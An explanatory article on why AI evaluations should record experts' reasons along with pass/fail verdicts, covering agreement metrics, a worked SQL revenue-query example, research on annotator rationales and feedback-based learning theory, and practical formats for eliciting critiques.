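# Recording the reasons behind expert judgments in AI evaluation

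## What a pass or fail verdict leaves out

AI developers and researchers evaluate a system by giving it tasks and judging what it produces. A program can check some outputs against an answer key. Legal memos and staffing analyses rarely have one, so evaluators ask people who do that work professionally. The expert reads the output and gives a *verdict*, which may be pass or fail, a score, or a choice of the better of two outputs. Most datasets keep the verdict as a *label*, with no explanation. If the expert does record an explanation, it is called the *reason*. Other terms for it in papers are rationale, critique and natural-language feedback.

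Evaluators use expert verdicts to score a system, and to train and test an *automated judge*, which is a language model prompted or trained to give verdicts on AI systems' outputs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, uses expert verdicts in all three ways. Its benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) covers 44 occupations, and for 220 of the tasks professionals compared unlabelled work by models and by people. They rated 47.6% of the deliverables from Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models, as good as or better than the human professional's. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so OpenAI also trained an automated judge to imitate the experts. Its verdicts matched the experts' 66% of the time, compared with 71% between one expert and another.

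Those last two figures measure *agreement*, which is how often or how closely two judges' verdicts match on the same items. A developer who adjusts a judge until it agrees with a set of expert verdicts learns little from its agreement on that same set. To test the judge, the developer needs a *held-out set* of expert-judged items that played no part in building it. *Build an expert judge*, a guide for web developers from Google's Chrome for Developers, recommends 15 to 20 fresh items. That is a weak test, because with 20 items one changed verdict moves the agreement by five percentage points.

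An expert can judge an output as a whole or against a *criterion*, one stated property such as "the total excludes cancelled orders". A *rubric* is a list of criteria with rules for scoring an output against them. A *codebook* gives written definitions, examples and boundary rules for a set of labels, so that two people who sort errors into "wrong source" and "wrong calculation" draw the line in the same place. Rubrics can be very detailed. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks, uses 71 criteria per task on average, and nearly every criterion comes with an expert's note on where the right answer is in the source files. A fail on such a narrow criterion gives part of the reason for the verdict, but it doesn't show whether the system misread a drawing or made an arithmetic mistake.

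### Accuracy, F1 and kappa

Suppose an expert passes 80 of 100 outputs and fails the other 20. Judge A passes everything. Judge B fails 20 outputs, 10 of which the expert also failed. Both judges have an *accuracy*, the share of outputs on which a judge's verdict matches the expert's, of 80%.

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Precision on fails | undefined | 50% |
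| Recall on fails | 0% | 50% |
| F1 on fails | 0 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.375 |

*Precision* here is the share of the judge's fail verdicts that the expert also gave, and *recall* is the share of the expert's fail verdicts that the judge also gave. *F1* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. Judge A matches none of the expert's fail verdicts, so its F1 is zero.

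*Cohen's kappa* corrects agreement for chance. Its formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each judge kept to their usual proportion of passes and fails. The expert and judge B each fail 20% of the outputs. By chance, they would both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of outputs and both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so p_e is 0.68 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

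Chrome for Developers recommends an agreement score of at least 0.61 between experts before anyone uses their verdicts to build an automated judge. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed protocol for testing AI in companies, sets the minimum at 0.6 and recommends that evaluators revise the rubric, not the system, when agreement is lower. Singh and colleagues report 96.2% agreement between their automated judge and experts, with a kappa of 0.91, which implies chance agreement of a little under 60%. Their criteria state the expected value, which probably explains much of the difference from the 66% agreement in GDPval, where the judge chose the better of two whole deliverables.

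All of these measures compare verdicts with verdicts. A judge that fails the right outputs on mistaken grounds gets full marks.

### The revenue query

A user asks a database assistant: "Show me revenue by customer segment for Q4 2024." The assistant writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The query joins the customer and order tables, keeps the orders created between 1 October and 31 December, and adds up their amounts by segment. An automated judge passes it because its syntax and joins are correct and it runs efficiently.

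In an example from Databricks' *MemAlign*, a vendor's account of its tool for correcting automated judges, an expert fails a revenue query that the automated judge passed. The query reads raw tables instead of the certified view (in effect, a ready-made table that the company has approved for reporting), doesn't filter out cancelled orders, and adds up amounts without converting currencies. The judge's reasons for passing it may all be true, but they don't bear on whether the total is revenue as this company counts it, and a language model is unlikely to have learned the company's definition in training.

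Suppose the dataset keeps only "fail". A later evaluator can count the item against the assistant's pass rate and mark the judge as wrong, but she cannot tell the assistant's developers what to fix. When a new version of the assistant answers the same request with a different query, the old label does not apply, and she has to ask the expert again.

With the three reasons, she can check for herself whether the new query reads the certified view, drops cancelled orders and converts the amounts. She can search the queries the judge has already passed for others that sum order amounts without filtering on status. She can also question the reasons. If the certified view already leaves out cancelled orders and holds converted amounts, switching to it fixes all three problems. If it doesn't, the developers have to fix each one separately.

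But she should not assume the three reasons are a complete list. The query's date range ends at "2024-12-31". If the database stores each order's time as well as its date, most SQL systems will read that as midnight at the start of the day, and the query will miss nearly all the orders from December 31. The expert did not mention this, perhaps because the column holds only dates or because three faults seemed enough. An evaluator who checked a repaired query only against the stored reasons could pass one that still omits nearly all of that day's revenue.

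Patwardhan and colleagues used reasons in this way on a larger scale. Their experts wrote justifications for their choices, and the researchers clustered these to see why each model lost to the human professional. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Win rates alone would not have shown this difference. The team then wrote a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its layouts, among other things, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. It is unclear how much the written reasons contributed to this improvement, since more than half of GPT-5's PDFs had contained stray black squares that anyone who opened the files could have noticed.

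### One verdict, incompatible reasons

Suppose two experts fail the revenue query because of how it handles currencies. One wants every amount converted to dollars. The other wants no conversion and a separate row for each currency. The dataset records two fails, so the experts appear to agree. If the query is then changed to convert everything to dollars, the first expert will pass it and the second will fail it, and an evaluator who has only the labels won't be able to tell why they now disagree.

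The best measurements of how often people give the same label for different reasons come from natural language inference, a task in which people read one text and decide whether a second sentence is true, false or possibly either. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, had at least ten people label each of 122 items and explain their choices. In one item, a speaker complains of being sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the second sentence is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators marked it false. One took both sentences to be about the same season, which is winter in the first text. The other took them to be about different seasons and reasoned that someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. Jiang and colleagues found that annotators gave the same label for different reasons in about 13% of the items.

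Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, sorted the explanations from that dataset and a similar one into eight kinds of reasoning. Even when all four annotators they studied chose the same label, two of their explanations fell into the same category only 62% of the time in one dataset and 76% in the other. Explanations in different categories can still be compatible, so the reasons conflicted less often than these figures suggest. The researchers also found annotators who gave the same reason for different labels. Two observed that a text did not say whether an author's hunches were realistic, but one labelled the item "either" and the other labelled it "false". They agreed about the text but differed over how to use the labels, which a better codebook can fix.

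A person can also give a different reason for the same label. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had the same annotators judge a sentence against a caption and later against the photograph that the caption described. In 391 cases the annotator kept the label and the researchers could compare the two explanations. The reason had changed in 157 of them. The researchers examined only items on which the pattern of disagreement had shifted between text and image, so the share may differ for other items. All of this evidence concerns everyday sentences and captions, where loose wording allows several readings, so specialists who share a rulebook may differ less.

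### Passes that depend on the test item

A common automatic test for database assistants runs the assistant's query and a reference query on the same database and compares the results. Alrashed, Özcan and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Shift*, describe a query that left out a required DISTINCT, the keyword that removes duplicate rows. It passed because the test database happened to contain no duplicates. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a query that should select only employees above a certain salary omits that condition but still passes if all the relevant employees in the test data earn more than that. The revenue query would also pass on a database with one currency and no cancelled orders, provided the raw tables and the certified view otherwise agreed, but its total would be wrong as soon as an order was cancelled.

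Someone who reads the query, and not just its result, can catch this. In live use, that may be the only option. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out that nobody has written a reference query for a question a user has just typed. Automated judges that read the query also make mistakes. Alrashed and colleagues tried one that had to come up with a small database on which the assistant's query and the reference would give different results. It caught the missing DISTINCT and every other flawed query, but it also rejected around 32% of the correct ones. These rates are rough because the benchmark has only 55 queries.

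Automated judges can themselves reach the right verdict for reasons that won't hold in other cases. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the reasons that models and human experts gave for their verdicts. One task asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters. The experts preferred the response that kept to the limit and named the product, and so did two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini. The larger model, o3, checked the lengths and matched three of the experts' four reasons. o3-mini matched none of them. It gave the winning response credit for its emoji and for stating that its advertisements were under 100 characters. It would probably give the same credit to a response that stated this but broke the limit.

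The best of the 19 models that Wang and colleagues tested recovered only about 40% of the experts' reasons. The scoring lowers that figure because each model could list only a fixed number of reasons and got no credit for a sound reason that the expert had not written down. *Judging the Justification* (2026) instead assesses whether a judge's argument gives valid, well-supported reasons for its verdict, without comparing it to a reference explanation.

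### Origin in text classification

*Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) is an early source for the practice of collecting reasons along with labels. A film review contains hundreds of words but is labeled only "positive" or "negative", so a program needs many examples to work out which words support the label. Machine learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. To address it, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko asked annotators to highlight the phrases that supported the label, which roughly doubled the time per review for most annotators.

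For each highlighted phrase, the researchers made a copy of the review with that phrase deleted, and trained the classifier to be less sure of the copy than of the original. For a positive review with features *x* and a copy with features *v*, the classifier's weights *w* should satisfy w·x − w·v ≥ μ, where μ is a margin that the researchers set. With 1,600 training reviews, this raised accuracy on 200 test reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%. When only half of the training reviews had highlights, accuracy was 91.7%. One of the researchers made all the highlights used in training, to support labels that were already fixed. The experiment therefore tested what a classifier can learn from reasons, but not whether those reasons record how anyone reached a verdict.

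In a smaller trial with several annotators, one highlighted "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason for a positive label, and another highlighted part of the same passage as a reason for a negative one. *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) then treated highlighting as a partly random process that varies by annotator.

Highlighting works when the evidence is in the text. Two of the expert's three objections to the revenue query are that the filter and the conversion are missing. The expert has to explain these in writing because the query has no phrase to highlight for either.

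## Why a reason rules out more possibilities than a verdict

Suppose an output can go wrong in 1,000 equally likely ways, and exactly one of them decided the expert's verdict. A pass or fail label carries at most one *bit*, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If all 1,000 faults lead to a fail, the label "fail" doesn't show which one decided the verdict. The name of the fault carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one item out of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

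In principle, an evaluator can get the same information from verdicts. If one of 1,000 suspected faults in a legal memo led to the expert's verdict, she can repair half of them, ask for a new verdict, and repeat this with the half that must contain the responsible fault. She would find it after ten verdicts. But it is hard to produce a memo with 500 chosen faults repaired and the other 500 left in. If she repairs one suspected fault at a time, she may need 999 verdicts.

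A fault's name can carry at most ten bits here. If half of all fails come from one common fault and the other 999 share the rest equally, a name carries about 6 bits on average. Both figures assume that the evaluator already has the list of faults and can match the expert's words to an item on it. Theorists have studied how much reasons help a learner that starts with less than this.

### Learning from a feature that separates two cases

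Dasgupta and colleagues introduced *discriminative feature feedback* in 2018 as a mathematical model of a teacher who explains corrections. Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, describes each round as follows:

1. A new case arrives.
2. The learner, which is a computer program, predicts a label and cites an earlier case with that label as its explanation.
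3. If the prediction is right, the teacher gives no feedback.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the correct label and a feature that separates the new case from the one the learner cited.

In Sabato's example, "has gills" separates a halibut from a dolphin and explains why the dolphin is not a fish. An expert reviewing database queries might give the same kind of reason. An automated judge passes a revenue query because the expert passed an earlier one that also added up order amounts by segment. The expert fails the new query and explains that, unlike the earlier one, it counts cancelled orders.

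The feature has to separate whole groups of cases, not just two animals. The model assumes that the cases fall into *m* groups, which the learner is not given in advance, and that all the cases in a group have the same label. It also assumes that for any two groups with different labels, some single feature is true of every case in one and of no case in the other. "Lives near the surface" may separate a particular dolphin from a particular halibut, but herring also live near the surface, so it doesn't separate mammals from fish.

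Real teachers make mistakes, and some cases don't fit any tidy grouping. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, give the penguin and the platypus as examples. A case counts as an *exception* if the teacher's label or feature for it doesn't fit the groups, and *k* is the maximum number of exceptions. Sabato's theorem is that the learner makes at most

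m(m − 1) + mk

mistakes, however many cases arrive and in whatever order. With 10 groups and 5 exceptions, that is 10 × 9 + 10 × 5 = 140.

### How the learner refines its rules

Sabato's algorithm stores the first case it sees and a list of rules. Each rule has a label, a representative case, and a list of conditions. If a new case meets all of a rule's conditions, the algorithm predicts that rule's label and cites its representative case. If no rule fits, the algorithm predicts the label of the first case.

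Suppose the first case is a halibut, labeled "fish". The learner has no rules yet, so it predicts "fish" for the next case, a dolphin. The teacher corrects it, and the learner creates a "mammal" rule with no conditions. That rule fits everything, so the learner predicts "mammal" for a cod and cites the dolphin. The teacher replies that the cod is a fish and has gills, and the learner adds "no gills" to the rule. The learner then mistakes a lizard for a mammal and adds "no scales". It still has no rule for reptiles and will create one when it next mistakes a reptile for a fish.

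Each correct feature removes a whole group from the rule and leaves the rule's own group intact. A rule therefore needs at most m − 1 conditions, one for each of the other groups. If it reaches m conditions, an exception must have either created the rule or supplied one of its conditions, so the learner deletes the rule.

The mistake bound follows from counting the rules. No two sound rules represent the same group, so there are at most m sound rules. Each exception can create or spoil only one more, so there are at most m + k rules in total. Each rule accounts for up to m − 1 mistakes, plus one more if the learner deletes it, and the learner deletes at most k rules. For 10 groups and 5 exceptions, the bound is 15 × 9 + 5 = 140. This count appears to omit the mistake that leads the learner to create a rule. Including those mistakes would raise the bound slightly, to 145 in this example.

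The number of possible features does not appear in the bound because the expert names the relevant one, so the learner never has to search for it. In the simplest case, a single feature decides every verdict and the expert always names it, so the learner needs only one correction. A learner that sees only verdicts can keep a list of the features that fit all the verdicts so far and predict what most of them imply. Each mistake then removes at least half of the list. With 1,000 possible features, this learner may make about 10 mistakes, and with unlimited features there is no limit on its mistakes.

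Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, drop the assumption about groups. They define a teacher as any way of labelling cases together with any way of choosing which feature to name, and ask how well a learner can do if it knows only that its teacher belongs to some set. They imagine an opponent who chooses the cases and corrections so that every prediction is wrong, while always staying consistent with at least one teacher in the set. The *DFF dimension* is the number of rounds the opponent can keep this up. They prove that it equals the lowest mistake bound that any learner that makes no random choices can guarantee.

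This lets them compare reasons with labels directly. They construct a set of teachers whose DFF dimension is 1, although no such learner could guarantee any finite limit on its mistakes from the labels alone. They also show that the dimension is at most R × M in a more ordinary setting, where each of R kinds of case has a definition with at most M conditions and everything else gets a default label. If a company had 20 known kinds of faulty query, each with a three-condition definition, a learner could find all the definitions while making at most 60 mistakes, provided the expert's corrections were always right.

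### Learning from feedback in words

Experts usually write sentences rather than pick a feature from a fixed set. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) models a learner that tries an action, such as submitting a query, and receives feedback in words. Each action also has a reward between 0 and 1 that measures how good it was. The learner never sees the rewards and has to work out from the words alone which action has the highest one.

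The learner considers many *hypotheses*, each of which describes the task completely enough to determine the reward of every action. A *hypothesis verifier* checks a hypothesis against the feedback on an action, and returns zero if they are consistent and a penalty otherwise. Like a software test, it can show that a hypothesis is wrong but not that it is right.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the learner bets on heads and the feedback is only "miss", all three probabilities are still possible. If the feedback adds that the coin seems to favour tails, that rules out 0.5.

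The researchers define a task's *transfer eluder dimension* to measure how hard the task is to learn. It is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, before each action, two hypotheses still fit all the earlier feedback but disagree substantially about that action's reward. The dimension is small if a little feedback is enough to settle how good the remaining actions are.

Xu and colleagues calculate it for a hidden solution with L steps and S options for each step. The revenue query fits this pattern loosely. Whoever writes it has to choose a table, a date range, which orders to count, how to treat currencies and how to group the results. With ten options for each of these five choices, the orders of magnitude are:

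| Feedback on a wrong solution | Order of the dimension | S = 10, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the whole solution | S^L | 100,000 |
| Place of the first error | S × L | 50 |
| Correction of the first error | L | 5 |
| The full solution | 1 | 1 |

If the expert gives only a verdict on the whole query, each failed attempt rules out one of 100,000 combinations. If the expert points to the first wrong choice, the learner can try the ten options for that choice until it is right, then move on to the next. If the expert also gives the correct option, every failed attempt settles at least one choice.

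These are orders of magnitude without constant factors, so the last column does not give exact numbers of attempts. The dimension can also overstate a task's difficulty. Xu and colleagues note that it can be infinite for a task that is trivial because the feedback states the best action.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to verdicts, because the top row allows only one verdict for the whole solution. Suppose the expert instead gives a separate pass or fail for each of the five choices. The learner can try the first option for every choice, then the second option for every choice, and so on, and will find the right option for each choice within ten attempts. That is fewer attempts than it would need if the expert gave the place of the first error, because five verdicts can carry up to 5 bits, while the place of the first error carries at most about 2.6. This works only if the expert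 can judge each choice independently of the others. A rubric with one criterion per choice gives this kind of feedback.

The researchers also built an algorithm, HELiX, which keeps the hypotheses that fit the feedback nearly as well as the best one does. If some action is best under all of them, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it tries the action with the highest reward under any one of them. In the games Battleship and Minesweeper, an approximate version using Claude 3.5 Sonnet collected more reward than the same model did when it chose each move by reasoning alone. Both versions received feedback in words, so the comparison supports this way of using such feedback but doesn't test whether words are better than verdicts.

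### What a wrong reason costs

A learner gains nothing from a reason unless it can tell what the reason rules out. A colleague can learn a great deal from "This isn't how we count revenue", but a language model that has never seen the company's definition learns almost nothing from it. In the theory, the learner has access to a verifier that determines what a reason rules out. In HELiX, a language model has to do this, and Xu and colleagues say it is uncertain how well current models can propose hypotheses that fit past feedback.

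Xu and colleagues also assume that the feedback is unbiased, meaning that individual reasons may be wrong, but on average the true hypothesis must fit the feedback at least as well as any other. An expert who always blames the first fault on the page would violate this assumption, and collecting more of her reasons would make the learner more confident in the wrong hypothesis. Experts can also be sincerely mistaken about what decided their verdicts.

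Scattered errors do less harm. If the expert names the right one of the 1,000 equally likely faults 90% of the time, and otherwise names one of the other 999 at random, her reason still carries about 8.5 bits. Even if she is right only half the time, it carries about 4 bits, which is more than any pass or fail label can. But the learner has to treat the reason as evidence rather than proof. If it permanently rules out the 999 faults she did not name, a single wrong reason eliminates the true fault.

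In Sabato's model, one exception can add up to m mistakes, or 10 with 10 groups. Suppose a learner's rule for passing revenue queries is sound except that it still allows queries that count cancelled orders. The expert fails one of these but blames its subquery (a query inside another query), which is harmless. The learner adds "no subquery" to the rule and stops passing good queries that contain one. It still passes queries that count cancelled orders if they have no subquery, so the expert has to correct it again. The bad condition stays until the rule has collected m conditions, when the learner deletes the whole rule, including its good conditions.

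A more cautious learner could wait for the expert to repeat a feature. Dasgupta and Sabato's 2020 algorithm adds a condition only after it has received the same feature more often than exceptions alone could explain. This protects its rules from isolated errors, but the learner must make another mistake to get each repetition. If all five exceptions could point to the same feature, the mistake bound for 10 groups is 915. The bound is 140 for the later algorithm, which accepts each feature at once and deletes rules that grow too long.

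The learner could also treat every exception as correct and divide the cases into smaller groups until everything fits. But Dasgupta and Sabato construct a case in which this turns one group with exceptions into more groups than there are features. With 1,000 features, there would be at least 1,001 groups, and m(m − 1) would exceed a million. A learner therefore needs some way to discard a reason it has already accepted.

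Sabato's algorithm uses m, the number of groups an expert's verdicts fall into, to determine when a rule is too long, but nobody is likely to know m in advance. Sabato gives a version that works without m, but for 10 groups and 5 exceptions its upper bound on the number of mistakes is more than 200,000. That bound is useless in practice for a dataset of a few hundred verdicts, although the algorithm may make far fewer mistakes than the bound allows.

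It is an open question whether any algorithm can, in general, limit each exception to a fixed number of extra mistakes. Sabato shows that one can if every group has its own label, because the learner can then use the correct label to identify which rule to repair. With m groups and k exceptions, the expected number of mistakes is at most 2m(m − 1) + 6k, so each exception adds six mistakes to the bound however many groups there are. For 10 groups, this is the better guarantee only when there are at least 23 exceptions. It also can't apply to 10 groups if the only labels are "pass" and "fail". The expert would have to use labels that name the kind of fault, such as those in a codebook.

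When a learner has only labels, a finite value of the corresponding dimension guarantees that its error rate can approach that of the best available rule, even if some labels are wrong. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that, for teachers in general, a finite DFF dimension gives no such guarantee when some of the teacher's feedback is wrong. For some sets of teachers, the learner can still reach the best error rate, but researchers don't know which properties of a set make this possible.

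### When finer feedback gives a worse ranking

Evaluations can get more than a bare verdict from an expert without asking for reasons. Many ask people which of two outputs is better and how strongly they prefer it. If one person strongly prefers output A and another slightly prefers output B, their choices alone give a tie, but the strengths put A ahead. It seems natural to conclude that the strengths will produce a better ranking.

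Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, prove that this can be wrong. They compare two ways of ranking items from the same answers. One adds up the strengths of the preferences, so a strong preference counts for more than a weak one. The other ignores strength and counts each answer as one win. With enough comparisons, counting wins makes fewer errors, and its advantage becomes overwhelming as comparisons accumulate.

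The explanation lies in how they model the answers. The better item is more likely to win, but once the winner is known, the stated strength does not depend on how far apart the two items are. It varies for other reasons, perhaps because some people like strong words. Adding up strengths instead of counting wins therefore adds variation without adding information about the ranking. In one of their simulated settings, with four levels of strength and two items close in quality, their formulas imply that a ranking from strengths needs about 22% more comparisons to be as accurate as a ranking from wins. With few comparisons, strengths can still do better, probably in part because counting wins often ends in a tie.

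The researchers report that an analysis of film ratings supports their result. The result would not necessarily hold where people do express stronger preferences when the difference is larger, which seems likely for at least some tasks. The strengths also don't have to be added up. A method that gave them no weight when they were noise would do as well as counting wins.

The result applies more directly to severity scores than to reasons. If "fails badly" and "fails slightly" mostly reflect the expert's temperament, an evaluator will get a better ranking by ignoring the difference. A reason such as "counts cancelled orders" is a claim about the query that someone can check. But if an expert writes "unclear" about nearly everything she fails, that reason adds almost nothing to the verdict.

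### Scrambled feedback

*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) tested what happens when a system receives the wrong explanations. In this method, a language model tries to improve on the best version so far of a text. An evaluator compares the new version with the old one, says which is better and explains why. The model sees all the explanations to date before its next attempt.

In one experiment the text was the written formula of a molecule, and the aim was a drug-like molecule that binds well to a given protein. Software supplied the feedback, which included chemical properties, predicted binding and comparisons with known compounds. The researchers also ran versions with less feedback, and one in which they shuffled the explanations so that each belonged to a different pair of molecules. The average scores for six proteins, where higher is better, were:

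| Feedback | Average score |
|---|---|
| Verdict and explanation | 9.908 |
| Verdict only | 8.168 |
| None | 8.127 |
| Shuffled explanations | 7.805 |

The verdict alone was hardly better than no feedback, and shuffled explanations were worse than none. But nearly half of the gap between the top two rows comes from a single protein, ADRB1, on which the scores were 10.623 and 5.863. On another protein, CDK2, the scores were closer, at 9.803 and 9.439. The explanations also contained measurements, so the verdict-only version lacked numbers as well as reasons. A conventional statistical method that used numerical scores and no written feedback averaged 9.463, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the numbers.

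For three of the proteins, the researchers also shuffled only some of the explanations. The score was lowest for all three when every explanation was shuffled, but for two of them, shuffling a quarter lowered the score more than shuffling half. On ADRB1, for example, the score fell from 10.62 to 9.28 with a quarter shuffled, but only to 10.21 with half. Chance probably accounts for differences of about a point between runs, so these results don't show how many wrong explanations the method can tolerate.

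Lee and colleagues then checked whether the model had acted on the explanations. They showed a language model a newly generated molecule with the true feedback and a scrambled version, in random order, and asked which one the molecule reflected more closely. It picked the true feedback in 81% of 400 comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that the content of the feedback influenced the new molecules, but not that the feedback was correct or that following it helped, since a model could follow bad advice just as closely. The scores bear on whether it helped, but the feedback was computed by software, which, unlike a human expert, does not get tired or misremember why it rejected a molecule.

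## How to ask experts for reasons, and about which cases

An expert who fails the revenue query because it counts cancelled orders could record that reason in any of these forms:

| Form | Example | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | "Counts cancelled orders, which finance doesn't book as revenue." | New tasks, when nobody knows the common faults yet |
| Marked passage | A highlight over the line that adds up the amounts | Long outputs with faults in particular places |
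| Category and severity | "Missing filter, major" | Large sets of similar outputs, when evaluators want to count faults |
| Deciding difference | "Query B leaves out cancelled orders and query A doesn't." | Choices between two outputs |

Free text lets experts record knowledge that isn't in the output, such as how the finance department defines revenue. But the reasons are hard to count. If one expert writes "includes cancelled orders" and another writes "no status filter", someone has to read both to see that they found the same fault.

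A marked passage shows where the fault is, which saves time in a 40-page memo, but it doesn't show what is wrong. If a lawyer highlights "the lease ends on 30 June", the date may be wrong, or right but unsupported, or irrelevant to the client's question. The expert can explain the fault in a few words beside each mark. An omission has no passage to highlight, but the expert can sometimes mark the source material that the output left out.

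The best-known scheme for recording the category and severity of errors is *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), which comes from translation. A professional translator marks each error and gives it a category, such as mistranslation, omission, terminology or punctuation, and a severity, such as minor or major. A formula then turns the errors into a score, commonly with 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one.

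Suppose one translation of a contract has five misplaced commas, and another turns 30 days' notice into 30 months. Both get 5 error points, although only the first is safe to sign. Evaluators should keep the list of errors, because the score alone doesn't show this difference. The list still leaves out why the expert thinks something is an error and what would have been right. It also works poorly when the main fault is in the text as a whole, such as a memo that answers the wrong question. Severity levels need definitions too, and "major" could mean that a reader who relied on the passage would do the wrong thing.

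A deciding difference records why an expert chose one output over another, so it leaves out any fault that both outputs share. For example, if two queries both wrongly count cancelled orders, the expert has no reason to mention the error, and the chosen query may still be unusable.

### When ratings and rankings conflict

People may also look for different things when they compare two outputs than when they judge each alone. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, gave 500 pairs of chatbot answers to crowd workers. Thirteen workers scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw both answers and chose the better one or called them equal. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined three of their verdicts. The ranking implied by the scores matched the direct comparison for only 40.6% of pairs.

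Most of these conflicts were mild. In about 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, about a third of the pairs in which both produced a winner. Conflicts were more common between answers of similar quality.

Different people did the rating and the ranking, so some conflict would have arisen even if the format had stayed the same. When workers compared answers, one worker agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting a tie against a winner as half an agreement. The ratings and rankings agreed 63% of the time by the same rule. The change of format may therefore add little to the usual disagreement between crowd workers, although two combined verdicts should agree with each other more often than a single worker agrees with a combined verdict.

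A smaller exercise in which workers explained their choices gives better evidence that the format matters. In one task, the chatbot had to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that named each of two people only once. Workers judged two answers, neither of which contained a blank. Two of the three workers who compared the answers preferred the longer one, and one of them explained that it turned the task into a riddle while the other answer was boring. The workers who scored the answers separately gave the longer one 2, 1 and 2, and the shorter one 4, 4 and 5. These workers had checked each answer against the instructions, and the longer one broke more of them.

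What people attend to probably depends on the task as well as on whether they compare answers or score them, so comparisons may not always favour lively answers, and scores may not always favour obedient ones. In their abstract, Bansal and colleagues describe a case in which people gave denser answers higher scores but preferred accuracy when they compared answers.

Whether people score answers or compare them can even affect which system appears better. The researchers trained one program on a language model's scores and another on its comparisons, and had each program pick the best of 64 answers from the same chatbot. When people judged the results by comparison, the program trained on comparisons raised the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the program trained on comparisons raised it by 4.3 points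 and the one trained on scores by 5. An evaluator who plans to report a pass rate should therefore ask experts why they passed or failed each output, and not reuse reasons they gave for choosing between two outputs.

### Questions for the expert

"Please explain your verdict" often produces a sentence that nobody else can use. More specific questions help. Here are six, with answers that an expert might give about the revenue query:

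| Question | Poor answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| What decided your verdict? | "The query is wrong." | "It counts cancelled orders, which finance doesn't book as revenue." |
| How could someone else check this? | "Look at the query." | "It filters only on the date. The status column shows which orders customers cancelled." |
| What change would have reversed your verdict? | "Getting the right total." | "Leaving out cancelled orders and converting everything to dollars. One without the other isn't enough." |
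| What did you notice that didn't affect the verdict? | "A few small things." | "It reads the raw tables. I'd accept that if the total were right." |
| When would the same thing be acceptable? | "Never." | "When the user asks how many orders customers placed, since that includes cancelled ones." |
| What didn't you check? | "Nothing." | "I didn't run the query, and I don't know whether the date column also stores times." |

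Asking the expert what would have reversed her verdict separates the faults that decided it from those she merely noticed. In the first account of this query, she raised three objections without saying which mattered. The answers above show that two of them each justify a fail and the third doesn't. When two faults each justify a fail, fixing only one won't change the verdict, so the expert should name the smallest set of changes that would. For a pass, she should name a change that would have made her fail the output.

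An evaluator can also test this answer by making the changes and asking the expert to judge the repaired query. If it still fails, the expert left something out or was mistaken about what decided her verdict. Having to explain a verdict may also change it.

Asking the expert what she didn't check helps with faults she doesn't mention, such as the possible loss of the December 31 orders. If she says she doesn't know whether the column stores times, a later evaluator will know to check this and won't take her silence about those orders as approval.

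Six questions are too many to ask about every case, but the first three are worth asking each time. The other three are most useful in the first few dozen cases, when the evaluator is still learning how the expert thinks, and whenever the expert hesitates.

### Critique shadowing

Hamel Husain, who has helped more than 30 companies set up evaluations, describes a simpler procedure in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, on his site hamel.dev. He calls it *critique shadowing*. The company finds the one person whose judgment matters most for the product, such as a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. That expert marks each output pass or fail on a single question, "Did the AI achieve the desired outcome?", and writes a critique explaining the verdict.

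The developers fix the obvious faults and then write a prompt for an automated judge that includes some of the expert's critiques as examples. They compare the judge's verdicts and critiques with the expert's and revise the prompt until the two agree well enough. Finally, they run the judge on more outputs, sort the failures by cause, and return to the expert when the system changes.

Husain says a new employee should be able to understand a critique, and he lists terseness as a common mistake. His best examples come from Honeycomb, a software company whose assistant turns plain English requests into database queries. One user asked for a count "per hour", and the assistant wrote a query that covered only one hour. The expert marked the query as a fail and explained that a request for hourly figures needs a range of at least 36,000 seconds, or ten hours, to show a pattern. A colleague can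 apply that rule to other queries or dispute it, perhaps by arguing that a full day would be more useful.

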